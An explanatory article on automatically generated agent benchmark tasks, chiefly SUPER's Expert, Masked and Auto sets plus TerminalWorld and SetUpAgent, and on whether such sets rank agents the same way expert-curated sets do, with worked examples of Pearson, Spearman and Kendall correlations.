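# Generating evaluation tasks automatically, and whether they rank AI agents as expert-curated tasks do

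## Why evaluation tasks are generated, and what it means for rankings to match

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers run several language models on the same set and compare the scores. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act in steps, running commands or tools and reading the results before choosing what to do next. Good tasks for agents are slow and expensive to write by hand, so some benchmark builders have a language model write them. A generated set can easily run to hundreds of tasks, but usually nobody has solved them, so it may not measure the same thing as an expert-curated set, whose tasks skilled people wrote or checked one by one. One way to find out is to run the same agents on both sets and see whether they rank in the same order.

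### An agent task and its gold answer

*SUPER* (2024), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, tests whether agents can run the code that accompanies research papers. In a typical task, the agent gets the address of a little-known code repository and must use the code to train a small language model, on a dataset the repository may not support, and report a metric such as the F1 score (a common measure of classification accuracy). The agent has to install the software packages, download the data, change the code that loads it, start the training script and fix whatever breaks, often an outdated package. The computation takes ten minutes at most, because the models are small and the instructions may limit training to the first ten examples.

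A language model cannot do any of this without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calls the model and scaffold together a system. An agent benchmark always scores the whole system. A scaffold may suit one model and hamper another, so the best system on a leaderboard may not contain the best model.

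Agentic benchmarks normally use a program to compare the agent's final outcome with a known correct one, called the gold answer (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*). For the task above, the gold answer is the F1 score that a correct run produces. Often nobody can look up that score because the paper never reported that experiment on that dataset, so somebody competent has to run the experiment.

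That person also finds details the task leaves unspecified. If the repository has no default batch size, for example, two careful people may pick different values and get different scores, and both would be right. *SUPER* therefore asked its experts to report every decision the task had left open, and added those decisions to the task text. It also re-ran each solution several times to make sure the numbers agreed to within 0.01.

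Using experts is expensive. They were freelancers who had experience running machine-learning experiments and had passed a pilot task. They earned $30 to $40 an hour and had four hours per task, in some cases up to six. Fifty solutions cost $6,580, and 45 tasks were kept, so each cost about $146, not counting the researchers' work writing the tasks and reviewing the solutions. At that rate, six hundred tasks would cost nearly $90,000. Longer tasks would cost more. At the same hourly pay, a task that takes a specialist forty hours would cost $1,200 to $1,600 in wages.

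So expert-curated sets stay small, and a small set quickly becomes less useful as a test, because a team that repeatedly adjusts its agent against the same 45 tasks will end up overfitting to them. Teams also want tasks to train on, and a few dozen are too few.

### Two substitutions

Benchmark builders who generate tasks usually change both who writes the tasks and how they are scored. A language model writes each task instead of an expert, for example by reading a repository's instructions and composing an experiment to run. Since nobody has solved the new task, there is no gold answer to compare results with, so builders fall back on an execution check, which tests only whether the code ran as required.

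Either substitution can be made without the other. A language model can write a task whose correct answer a program then computes, and an execution check can score tasks that experts wrote. When a generated set ranks agents differently from an expert-curated one, the cause may therefore be the tasks or the check. The tasks might be impossible or rely too heavily on one skill. The check gives full credit to a training run that finishes with the wrong settings.

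Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of benchmark validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that a positive result shows the agent actually succeeded. Generating tasks puts task validity at risk, and grading them with execution checks puts outcome validity at risk. Established benchmarks have both problems too. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned nothing succeeded 38% of the time and beat an agent built on GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible by design and an empty reply counted as a correct refusal. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs with unit tests that people had vetted, wrong fixes could still pass the tests, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect as a result. An expert-curated set is the best reference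 available, but if a generated set disagrees with it, that alone does not show which set is wrong.

### Score, order and gap

Suppose one system solves 40% of an expert-curated set and another solves 30%. A generated set might reproduce both scores, keep the order and the ten-point gap but shift both scores up or down, or keep only the order.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost the same order. The gaps between models widened, with each point of difference on the old test becoming about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model led an early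 convolutional network by 9.9 points on the old images and 18 points on the new ones.

Even here, the order was less reliable among models with similar scores. The top model on ImageNet fell to third on the new images and the fourth rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on those images.

Later papers build on results of this kind. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is similar in size to ImageNet but different in most other ways. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. The paper concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses validity theory to reach a similar view. It argues that a claim about which model is better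 on ImageNet is more modest than a claim about error rates, and that the evidence supports it better.

It is less clear how far this applies to generated agent tasks. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) adds the condition that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data, which competing language models did not. Recht's team also imitated the original procedure when building the second test set, whereas a generated set deliberately changes who writes the tasks and often how they are scored. The image results make it reasonable to hope that rankings will hold even when scores change, but researchers still have to check this for each generated set.

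### Three measures of agreement

Checking means putting a number on ranking agreement, that is, on how far two sets put the same systems in the same order. Three coefficients are in common use. All run from −1 to 1. Take four invented systems, with the percentage of tasks each solves on an expert-curated set and on two generated ones:

| System | Expert-curated set | Easy generated set | Near copy |
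|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 72 | 41 |
| B | 30 | 66 | 30 |
| C | 14 | 62 | 12 |
| D | 12 | 24 | 13 |

On the easy set, every score is 12 to 48 points higher, but the order is still A, B, C, D. On the near copy, no score changes by more than two points, but C and D swap places.

Pearson correlation works on the scores themselves. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the scores of system $i$ on the two sets, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their averages, it is

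$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, so adding ten points to every score, or doubling every score, leaves it unchanged. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between scores lowers it. For the expert-curated set and the easy set, the numerator is 640 and the denominator is about 871, which gives 0.73. For the expert-curated set and the near copy, it is 0.996.

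Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to rank positions. When no two systems tie, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of system $i$ among $n$ systems, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The easy set has $\rho = 1$. On the near copy, two systems each move by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. A pair of systems is concordant if both sets put the same one ahead and discordant if they do not. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs,

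$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four systems make six pairs. The easy set keeps all six in order, so tau is 1. The near copy keeps five in order and reverses one, so tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

The example is deliberately lopsided to show that the coefficients can rank the two generated sets in opposite ways. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to judge automatic scores for machine translation, makes the same contrast. Pearson favours a measure whose relationship is noisy but roughly linear, while Kendall favours one whose relationship is curved but which orders everything correctly. Spearman can favour either. The study recommends reporting Pearson and Kendall together when both order and spacing matter.

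Tau is the easiest of the three to interpret, because the share of wrongly ordered pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$ (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*). *TaskBench* (2023) reports an average tau of 0.89 between its rankings and human evaluation and describes tau as the proportion of aligned pairs, but if there are no ties, a tau of 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs agree. *Benchmark^2* (2026) counts an average tau above 0.7 as high consistency between benchmarks and anything below 0.4 as low, even though a tau of 0.7 leaves 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

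Tied scores are common on small sets and need a correction. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so the simple formula cannot reach 1 when ties occur. The variant tau-b replaces the denominator with $\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}$, where $n_0$ is the total number of pairs and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second sets.

The two rank coefficients also don't depend on where in the ranking a reversal happens. Spearman and Kendall would have the same values if A and B, which are ten points apart at the top of the table, had swapped places instead of C and D.

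A ranking's tau is sometimes better compared with the tau a human judge achieves than with a perfect 1. In information retrieval, the study of search engines, people disagree about which documents are relevant to a query. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that this did not undermine comparisons between search systems, because rankings from different sets of judgments correlated very highly. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* then used the same kind of comparison to test Qaviar, a program meant as a cheap substitute for human judges. Over 41 question-answering systems, Qaviar's ranking had a tau of 0.920 with the official ranking by three judges, while a single human judge averaged 0.956 against the same ranking. Qaviar therefore reversed 4% of the pairs of systems, and a single judge about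 2%.

Two sets of real data can take the place of the two judges. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of bibliographic tasks, compares its ranking of 24 text-embedding models with the rankings from two natural collections. The two natural rankings correlate at 0.958. On an earlier, smaller panel of models, the synthetic ranking correlated at 0.877 with one natural ranking and 0.777 with the other.

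### Who relies on the order

Developers have the most use for rankings. A team improving an agent wants to know, many times a week, whether a new prompt, tool or training checkpoint beats the old one. Bowyer and colleagues point out that running every checkpoint through dozens of benchmarks delays decisions and uses computing power that could go into training. A task set that runs quickly, uses little computing power and ranks versions correctly is therefore useful to developers even if its scores mean little. But successive versions of one agent tend to perform similarly, and similar agents are the ones whose order tends to change between task sets.

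Buyers choosing a model also need to know whether a benchmark's ranking holds in real use, less often but with more at stake each time. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes in a company, and compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on forecasts of real changes. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.92. The benchmark picked the better real-world forecaster in 89% of pairs of models. Choosing by price would have been right for 67% of pairs, and choosing by LMArena, a public leaderboard of crowd votes, for 60% of the pairs it covers. One model ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on the real changes, in a part of the table where five models had nearly equal scores.

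Leaderboard readers include policy makers as well as engineers. Hardy and colleagues note that agent rankings now appear in technical reports, system cards and policy discussions. These readers often mistake a ranking of systems for a ranking of models, and a generated task set can reproduce the order of systems faithfully without making it safer to infer the order of models.

Some decisions require more than a ranking. A firm considering letting an agent work unsupervised needs to know how often it fails, which a first-place ranking among twelve agents doesn't show. A firm choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one needs to know how much their performance differs. *RamanBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing spectroscopy data, ranks models by Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses. A model that narrowly loses every comparison gets the same Elo rating as one that loses every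 comparison badly, so the paper also reports two measures that depend on the size of the difference.

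## From 45 expert-solved tasks to 604 generated ones: how SUPER was built

The *SUPER* team built three sets of tasks, all from repositories listed in Papers With Code, a database that links research papers to their code. People wrote and solved the tasks in the Expert set. The Masked set contains sub-problems taken from those solutions, with much of the work already done for the agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the tasks in the Auto set, and nobody has solved them.

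| Set | Tasks | Origin | Gold answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 45 | Researchers wrote them, hired experts solved them | Yes | Match with the gold answer; landmarks for partial credit |
| Masked | 152 | Researchers cut them out of the expert solutions | Yes | Same as Expert |
| Auto | 604 | GPT-4o wrote them from README files | No | Whether the named script ran |

### Writing and solving the Expert tasks

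The researchers sampled repositories from 2021 or later whose papers deal with text. They searched each one by hand for an experiment that someone could run from the README (the instruction file on a repository's front page) or a script in the repository. In each task, the agent has to run one such experiment. Whenever possible, the researchers made the task harder by requiring a dataset or model that the documentation does not cover. If the repository already supports the dataset, the agent may only have to change one line in a configuration file. Otherwise it may have to write new code to read the data and rename the columns.

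Most of the repositories are obscure. In September 2024 they had a median of 14 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, compared with 12,557 for the repositories in SWE-bench. Less popular code tends to have worse documentation, and the team wanted the benchmark to include that difficulty because researchers face it when they try to reuse each other's work.

A finished task consists of the repository, the experiment, the values to report and their format, and a list of implementation instructions. In one sample task from *SUPER*, the agent must fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases. The agent must use GaLore, a memory-saving training method, and report accuracy and F1 score. The implementation instructions limit the data to ten examples per split and the training to one pass, and they fix the learning rate, batch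 size, random seed and several other settings, so that all correct runs give the same numbers.

Limits on computation do not necessarily make a task easier. To load only ten examples, an agent has to find where the code loads the data. It also has to get code written for a graphics processor (GPU) to run on an ordinary processor (CPU), because the benchmark provides no GPUs.

The experts worked in Google Colab, an online service for notebooks, which are documents that show each block of code with its output below. The team told them to keep default settings, follow the README and change the repository's code as little as possible. The notebook had to run from top to bottom without user input. Each expert also submitted the answers, the exact version of the repository and the versions of all installed packages, so that others could reproduce the solution after the software had changed. Experts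 were supposed to skip any task where installation alone took more than an hour.

The researchers then checked that each solution followed the task and ran in the benchmark's environment, and that the expert had recorded every decision the task left open. They asked for corrections or fixed problems themselves. They discarded solutions that needed a different version of Python and a few tasks that the experts could not get to run.

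This selection affects any comparison with generated tasks. Each Expert task was finished by a competent person within the time allowed, in one particular environment. This makes the gold answers more trustworthy, but it also means the set lacks some of the worst installation problems that real repositories cause.

Manual review also misses some errors. In another sample task, built on a repository for model distillation (training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher"), the agent is told to train a teacher model, train a teacher model again, and then report the student's score. The second "teacher" is presumably a slip for "student". An agent can probably work that out, but the written task differs slightly from the one the expert solved.

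The average gold solution has 44.3 lines of code in 14.4 cells. An agent usually needs more than that, because the experts could read files in an editor or browser, while an agent has to issue a command each time it looks at one. The experts also did not always keep their failed attempts in the notebook.

### Accuracy and landmarks

An answer may contain several values, for example an accuracy and an F1 score. An agent's accuracy on a task is the share of values that match the gold answer to within 0.01. This depends only on the agent's answer, so an agent can get full marks with a solution very different from the expert's.

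An agent that installs everything and loads the data but fails to train the model gets zero for accuracy, the same as one that fails at the first command. To give credit for progress, the researchers picked two to six landmarks from each gold notebook, about three on average. A landmark is output that shows a particular step worked, such as a line announcing that training has completed or a data-loading progress bar that has reached 100%. The landmark score is the percentage of landmarks that appear anywhere in the agent's outputs.

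A full landmark score doesn't mean the answer is right, because a training script prints the same closing line when the learning rate is wrong. An agent can also get an answer right with a low landmark score, though the team designed the landmarks to make this unlikely. In the 2024 tests, Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, scored 1.1% accuracy on the Expert set with a landmark score of zero when it ran in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for fixing software bugs. Since 1.1% of 45 tasks is about half a task, the agent must have got part of an answer right without printing any landmarks, either by guessing or by taking a different route from the one in the gold notebook.

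The two measures can also rank systems differently. With GPT-4o on the Expert set, SWE-Agent had higher accuracy than ReAct-SUPER, the team's own scaffold (16.3% against 14.4%), though the difference is small enough to be chance. ReAct-SUPER got further on average, with a landmark score of 42.6% against 36.8%.

Landmarks come from gold solutions, which the Auto tasks lack, so the team needed an even weaker check for that set.

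### Cutting solutions into the Masked set

Whole tasks give developers little information about what an agent can do. If a task has ten steps and the agent fails at the third, developers can't tell whether it could have done the other seven, and an improvement at the fifth step doesn't change the score. To address this, the team removed a block of code from a gold solution and asked the agent to supply only that block.

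They did this by hand. They grouped the cells of a gold notebook into blocks by purpose, such as all the cells dealing with the dataset. They chose a block to remove and a later cell as the goal, preferring goals with an obvious sign of success. Then they identified the remaining cells that did not depend on the removed block. These cells run before the agent starts, and the agent gets a short description of what is left to do.

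Suppose a gold notebook downloads a repository, installs its packages, prepares the data, adapts the code to run on a CPU and finally runs a script called train.py. Code written for GPUs often contains the call `.cuda()`, which moves data to the GPU and fails on a machine that does not have one. The expert's solution was to delete this call in several places. The sub-problem is then built like this:

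1. The researchers remove the cells in which the expert deleted the calls.
2. Downloading, installing and preparing the data do not depend on those cells, so they run in advance. The agent sees them and their output as part of its own history, with a note that the user ran them.
3. The agent reads that some steps are done, that it should now make the code run on a CPU, and that its goal is to run train.py successfully.
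4. It has to find the calls, remove them and start the script.
5. When train.py finishes, it prints metrics, and the benchmark compares the agent's answer with the gold one.

The gold solutions to CPU problems average only 5.1 lines. Other kinds of sub-problem need more, and the agents' success rates in 2024 varied widely between kinds:

| What is missing | Sub-problems | Lines in gold solution | Accuracy |
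|---|---|---|---|
| Loading and adapting data | 36 | 22.7 | 27% |
| Setting up the configuration | 19 | 8.2 | 38% |
| Reaching the final goal, such as evaluating the model and reporting metrics | 38 | 6.5 | 43% |
| Installing compatible packages | 30 | 4.1 | 54% |
| Fixing other errors | 14 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Running on a CPU | 11 | 5.1 | 73% |
| Other | 4 | 3.8 | not reported |

Agents did best on problems that produced a specific error message. Adapting a data loader to a new dataset produces no such message at the start, so the agent has to read the repository's code to see how it works. Agents often skipped this step and invented options instead, for example passing `n_examples=10` to a script that had no such argument. Once they had chosen an approach, they did not reconsider it until it failed.

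Agents scored much higher on the sub-problems in the Masked set than on the whole tasks in the Expert set. The best agent solved 46.1% of the sub-problems and 16.3% of the whole tasks, while Mixtral in SWE-Agent solved 9.5% and 1.1%. Weak systems' scores can therefore differ more on the Masked set, which helps rank them.

But masking cannot produce an unlimited supply of tasks, because every sub-problem needs an expert solution and a person to cut it up. The 152 sub-problems also come from only 45 notebooks, an average of 3.4 each. Sub-problems from the same notebook share a repository and its quirks, so the full set provides less independent information than 152 separate tasks would.

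### Generating the Auto set

The team meant the Auto set for developing and training agents, and recommended the Expert and Masked sets for reporting results. Some noise in the tasks is tolerable in training, where developers fine-tune models on records of earlier attempts or on feedback from the environment.

Generation started with 5,915 repositories, all those that Papers With Code listed for text papers from 2021 or later. A program tried to download each one. It dropped those that failed to download or had no README, and those that used the paid interfaces of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because running them could cost money or stop working. GPT-4o then answered four questions about each remaining repository:

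1. Can it run on one of about thirty well-known datasets?
2. Can it run on a CPU, even if slowly?
3. Can it use a model from one of ten families, such as BERT or GPT-2?
4. Does the README show how to start an experiment with a Python or Bash file?

Only repositories with four positive answers stayed in. There were 1,006 of them, or 17% of the original list.

The team calls this filter conservative and thinks it probably removed usable repositories. Under the second question, for instance, GPT-4o must reject code that aims to improve the use of GPUs. GaLore could easily fail on that ground because its main purpose is to save GPU memory, yet an expert ran it on a CPU for the Expert set.

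The questions also influence what kind of task can be generated. The first requires a standard dataset that the repository already supports, and the fourth requires an example command that an agent can more or less copy. For the Expert tasks, the researchers looked for datasets that the documentation did not cover. The two sets therefore began to differ at the filter, before GPT-4o wrote any tasks.

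GPT-4o then read each README and wrote one task. The prompt required a goal that reflects what the repository is for, one specific dataset, one model and one script to run. The script had to run an experiment, not just process data or start a server. The model had to be the smallest of its family, to keep computation low. GPT-4o could skip a repository if the README named no dataset or model, or gave no example of how to run a script. Afterwards, a program removed tasks whose script did not exist in the repository or was not a Python or Bash file.

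That eliminated about 40% of the 1,006 candidates and left 604 tasks, each from a different repository. The abstract in the conference's online record gives the total as 602, but the text and tables of the published *SUPER* paper give 604.

One of the generated tasks, paraphrased in full, is to run probability-based prompt selection on the SST-2 dataset, with OPT-125m as the base model, using the script run_prompt_selection.py. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and OPT-125m is a very small language model. Unlike the GaLore task, this one doesn't specify a metric to report, a learning rate or a random seed.

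These omissions do not harm the Auto set's own scoring, because its execution check, Script-Executed, tests only whether the named script ran for at least ten seconds without an exception. But anyone who wanted to turn an Auto task into one with a gold answer would first have to choose the missing settings and write them into the task.

Auto tasks still required far less labour. Each took two requests to GPT-4o, one for the filter and one for the text, plus a small share of the time spent writing the prompts, instead of hours of paid expert work.

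### How many generated tasks are possible

Nobody had to solve the Auto tasks, so unsolvable ones could go unnoticed. To estimate how many were solvable, the researchers sampled 100 and judged 81 feasible. *SUPER* does not report whether anyone ran the tasks to judge this or only inspected them.

Most of the failures among the other 19 came from missing resources. A dataset link was dead or led to a restricted page, or the repository lacked some of the code. Some tasks were conceptually flawed. For example, GPT-4o wrote a task that required using a discriminative model, which sorts inputs into classes, to generate text. An expert would probably have noticed the conceptual flaws while writing the tasks, and would certainly have discovered the missing resources while solving them.

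If the sample is representative, about 115 of the 604 tasks are impossible, though with a sample of 100 the true number could plausibly be anywhere between 75 and 170.

If no agent can pass the impossible tasks, they lower every score by the same factor and don't change the ranking. A perfect agent would then score about 81%. The ranking could change, however, if some agents pass these tasks anyway. When a dataset is missing, an agent could substitute another one, and the script might run without an exception. An agent that correctly reported the data as missing would get no credit. The generated set would then reward improvising, which an expert-curated set with gold answers would penalise. The team doesn't describe any such case, but nothing in the scoring rule prevents it.

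The share of feasible tasks probably also falls over time. Agents working on any of the three sets rely on GitHub, package servers and externally hosted datasets, all of which can change independently of the benchmark. The Expert tasks at least have a record of package versions that once worked together, but no one has made such a record for the Auto tasks, and the 81% figure dates from 2024.

### What the Auto tasks test

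GPT-4o wrote the 604 Auto tasks from READMEs. The only thing they share with the 45 tasks in the Expert set is the database the repositories came from. Only the Masked set is derived from the expert solutions.

If agents rank similarly on Expert and Masked, that is partly because both sets use the same repositories and many of the same answers. Agreement between Auto and either of the other two is better evidence, because the tasks have separate origins. The team compared agents on Auto and Masked and found the order mostly consistent, but they tested only six systems.

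The Auto tasks also focus more narrowly on installing the right packages and getting an experiment to start. Expert tasks require this too, but they can also involve adding a dataset that the repository doesn't support, with a different format and different column names. Judging by the results on the Masked set, the Auto tasks concentrate on what agents did fairly well in 2024 (packages, 54%, and error messages, 61%) and largely leave out what they did worst (data, 27%). Two agents that install software equally well but differ in how carefully they read unfamiliar code could score far apart on the Expert set and nearly the same on the Auto set.

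The Auto tasks are still hard. Some need a different version of Python, a requirement the researchers had excluded from the Expert set. In others, the agent has to follow links from the README through several web pages to find the data. The best agent in 2024 got the named script to run in fewer than one in five of the Auto tasks it was tested on. But the difficulty lies more in setting up the experiment than in the experiment itself, and an agent can overcome it without understanding much of what the code does.

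### Scores since 2024

The 2024 results now have mainly historical interest. The team tested four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B.

A year later, the Expert set became part of *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eleven benchmarks that test agents on scientific research, from searching the literature to running whole projects. Like *SUPER*, it comes from the Allen Institute for AI. *AstaBench* uses the 45 Expert tasks for testing, under the name SUPER-Expert, and 50 Auto tasks for validation, so developers can try out changes on those 50 before running the final test.

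This is close to the intended use in *SUPER*, where generated tasks are for development and expert-solved ones are for published results. That division works only if changes that help on the Auto tasks also help on the Expert tasks. A developer who tunes an agent on the Auto tasks will learn a lot about how it handles installation but little about how it copes with new data formats. The Auto tasks also have no gold answers, so an agent that runs the right script with the wrong settings can appear to succeed until it is tested on the Expert tasks.

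Bragg and colleagues ran many of the same models in several scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model writes down a thought, takes an action and reads the result. Smolagents Coder is a general-purpose scaffold for agents that act by writing code, and Asta Code is a scaffold the institute designed for coding tasks. These are some of the accuracies on SUPER-Expert, in percent:

| Model | ReAct | Smolagents Coder | Asta Code |
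|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.1 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.6 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.6 | 11.7 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.1 | 16.8 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.9 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

GPT-5 had the best score in the table with ReAct and the worst with Smolagents Coder. With Asta Code, it scored below GPT-4.1, an older model. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for workflows like ReAct's, making it less able to adapt to others. On the Expert set, a different model came first with each of the three scaffolds. If a generated set ranked models differently from the Expert set, the cause might therefore only be a different scaffold.

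The scores are also imprecise. In *AstaBench*, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 in ReAct runs from about 28% to 54%, and GPT-5 mini's score lies well inside it. This interval reflects how much the score might change with a different sample of tasks. Comparing two task sets requires this kind of interval. The original paper reported a much smaller margin for its best score, 2.1 points, but that margin measures variation across three runs on the same 45 tasks.

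Even the same model in a similar scaffold can get different scores when different teams test it. GPT-4o in ReAct scored 12.2% in 2024 and 5.9% in *AstaBench*. That is a difference of about three of the 45 tasks, which could be due to chance or to differences in prompts, tools and limits. The rise in the best score from 16.3% to 41.1% is too large for these factors to explain. But the 41.1% comes from 2025 models, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones, so it is weak evidence of how hard the Expert set is for the best agents of late 2026.

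Running GPT-5 in ReAct on the Expert set cost about 59 cents per task, or $27 in total, less than half a percent of what the team had paid for the solutions. Once experts have solved a set of tasks, anyone can reuse it for very little money, so cost is no longer a reason to prefer generated tasks.

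## Generating tasks together with their own answers or tests

The Auto tasks in *SUPER* have no gold answers. Later pipelines produce each task with a reference solution, or with tests that a correct solution must pass, and then run the two together. The solution may come from a recording of someone doing the work, from the history of a code repository, or from the same language model that wrote the task. A pipeline depends more on its own checks when a person has supplied less of the solution.

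### Rebuilding tasks from terminal recordings

Programmers share recordings of their terminal sessions on the website asciinema. Each recording is a text log of the commands they typed and the computer's responses. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned such recordings into agent tasks. Since the person in the recording has already done the work, the pipeline only has to infer the goal, rebuild a similar machine and write tests for the result.

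They collected 80,870 recordings and kept 9,492. The two largest filters removed about 37% of the recordings for being trivial or containing private or dangerous material, and about 27% for using full-screen programs such as text editors. For each remaining recording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an instruction and a reference solution. The instruction describes the result the person wanted without naming any commands. The reference solution is a script of the recorded commands without the typos and failed attempts. It saves its result to a named file so that a test can find it.

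A recording doesn't show what software and files were on the person's machine, so a coding agent, Claude Code, builds a container (an isolated environment with its own software and files), runs the reference solution in it and repairs whatever breaks. The environment counts as reproduced if the solution finishes with exit code 0, meaning no error occurred. This worked for 5,035 tasks. Of the environments that failed to build, over 90% ran out of budget or hit errors in the software managing the process. Less than 2% failed for reasons such as a missing download, so a bigger budget would probably have let some of the others build.

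### Three trials for a set of tests

Like *SUPER*'s Script-Executed check, an exit code of 0 doesn't show that the result is right. Chu and colleagues therefore had the agent compare the container's files before and after the reference solution ran, and write tests for the differences. The tests then go through three kinds of trial, each in a fresh container:

| Trial | What runs | Required outcome | Error it catches |
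|---|---|---|---|
| All-passing | The full reference solution | Every test passes | Tests that reject a correct solution |
| No-operation | Nothing | Every test fails | Tests that pass before any work happens |
| Partial | The reference solution with steps removed | At least one test fails | Tests that accept incomplete work |

In an invented example, the task is to count the distinct visitor addresses in a web server's log and write the number to a file. The reference solution extracts the addresses, sorts them, removes duplicates and counts the rest, which gives 412. The agent's first test only checks that the file exists. The reference solution passes this test and doing nothing fails it, as required. But a partial solution that doesn't remove duplicates also creates the file, with 1,903 in it, and passes when it should fail. The agent then adds a test that the number is 412. If it had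 also mistakenly tested for a second file that the reference solution never creates, the reference solution would have failed that test, exposing the mistake.

When a trial fails, the agent repairs the tests. If the tests check something the instruction doesn't mention, the agent can add it to the instruction. Only about 11% of the tasks that eventually passed needed more than one round. The pipeline dropped the tasks it could not repair, most of which it had classified as unsolvable or impossible to check. This left 1,530 tasks, or 1.9% of the original recordings.

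The no-operation trial is easy to run and useful even for expert-written tasks. It would have flagged the τ-bench airline tasks that an agent could pass by returning nothing.

All three trials rely on the reference solution being right. In the example, `uniq`, the usual command for removing duplicates, only removes them from neighbouring lines, so the addresses have to be sorted first. If the language model had dropped the sorting step when it cleaned up the recording, the script would still finish without errors but might write 977. The agent would then write a test requiring 977. The full solution would pass, and doing nothing or stopping halfway would fail, so the task would enter the benchmark. An agent that correctly answered 412 would get no credit. Running the solution against the tests can't reveal this error because the tests were based on the solution's output.

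A human audit also found tasks that had drifted from the original goal. Three of the researchers examined 150 randomly chosen tasks. For each one, they first read only the recording and wrote down what the person was trying to do, then compared this with the generated task. By majority vote, they judged 136 tasks (90.7%) faithful to the recording. The other 14 had passed all three trials, but some kept only a secondary step and others replaced the real work with a mock-up. At that rate, about 140 of the 1,530 tasks test something other than what the person was doing. These tasks can still have correct answers, and the audit did not separately measure how many reference solutions were wrong.

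In successful attempts, the median overlap between the agent's commands and those in the reference solution was only 21.4%, so the tests do accept other methods. For example, agents passed after extracting login details from recorded network traffic with different tools from the ones in the recording. It is less clear whether the tests are too strict. According to Chu and colleagues, the agent followed a reasonable procedure in 66.4% of failed attempts but got a meaningful detail of the result wrong. In one case, the test fairly rejected a network rule written in standard Kubernetes syntax because the instruction required a different syntax. But a test that is too strict would also produce many failures that look nearly correct.

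Four of the researchers reviewed a subset of 200 tasks. They ran each reference solution step by step, repaired environments where necessary and checked that each task's instruction stated everything the tests required. This still takes skilled people, but they review tasks instead of writing and solving them. The paper doesn't state what generating the tasks cost.

### Code changes that came with tests

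In software repositories, developers have often already written the solution and the tests. On GitHub, someone reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a developer submits a "pull request" that changes the code and may add tests. SWE-bench turned such pairs into tasks. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the change, and its own change has to pass the developer's tests. Setting up the software environments by hand limited SWE-bench to 12 repositories.

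Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, automated this step for Python with a program called SetUpAgent. It works in three phases:

1. A language model reads the README, the configuration files for automatic testing and linked web pages, and extracts commands for installing and testing the software. SetUpAgent excludes package versions released after the issue, so the environment matches the code's age.
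2. SetUpAgent runs the commands in a clean container. The model reads any error messages and corrects the commands, for up to four rounds.
3. The model judges from the output whether the installation worked, and a program counts the test results. At least 95% of the tests must pass.

The pipeline then runs all the tests, including the new ones from the pull request, before and after the developer's fix. At least one test has to fail before the fix and pass after it. This is similar to combining TerminalWorld's no-operation and all-passing trials. The pipeline has no equivalent of the partial trial, so it doesn't check whether the tests would reject an incomplete fix.

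Vergopoulos and colleagues started with the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages. Of these, 2,377 had a repository with a permissive licence and a suitable pull request, and SetUpAgent could set up 514 of them. Further pull requests from those repositories produced SWEE-Bench, a set of 885 tasks from 366 repositories. A second set, SWA-Bench, has 535 tasks from 44 software applications. SetUpAgent took about 30 seconds per repository on average when building SWA-Bench.

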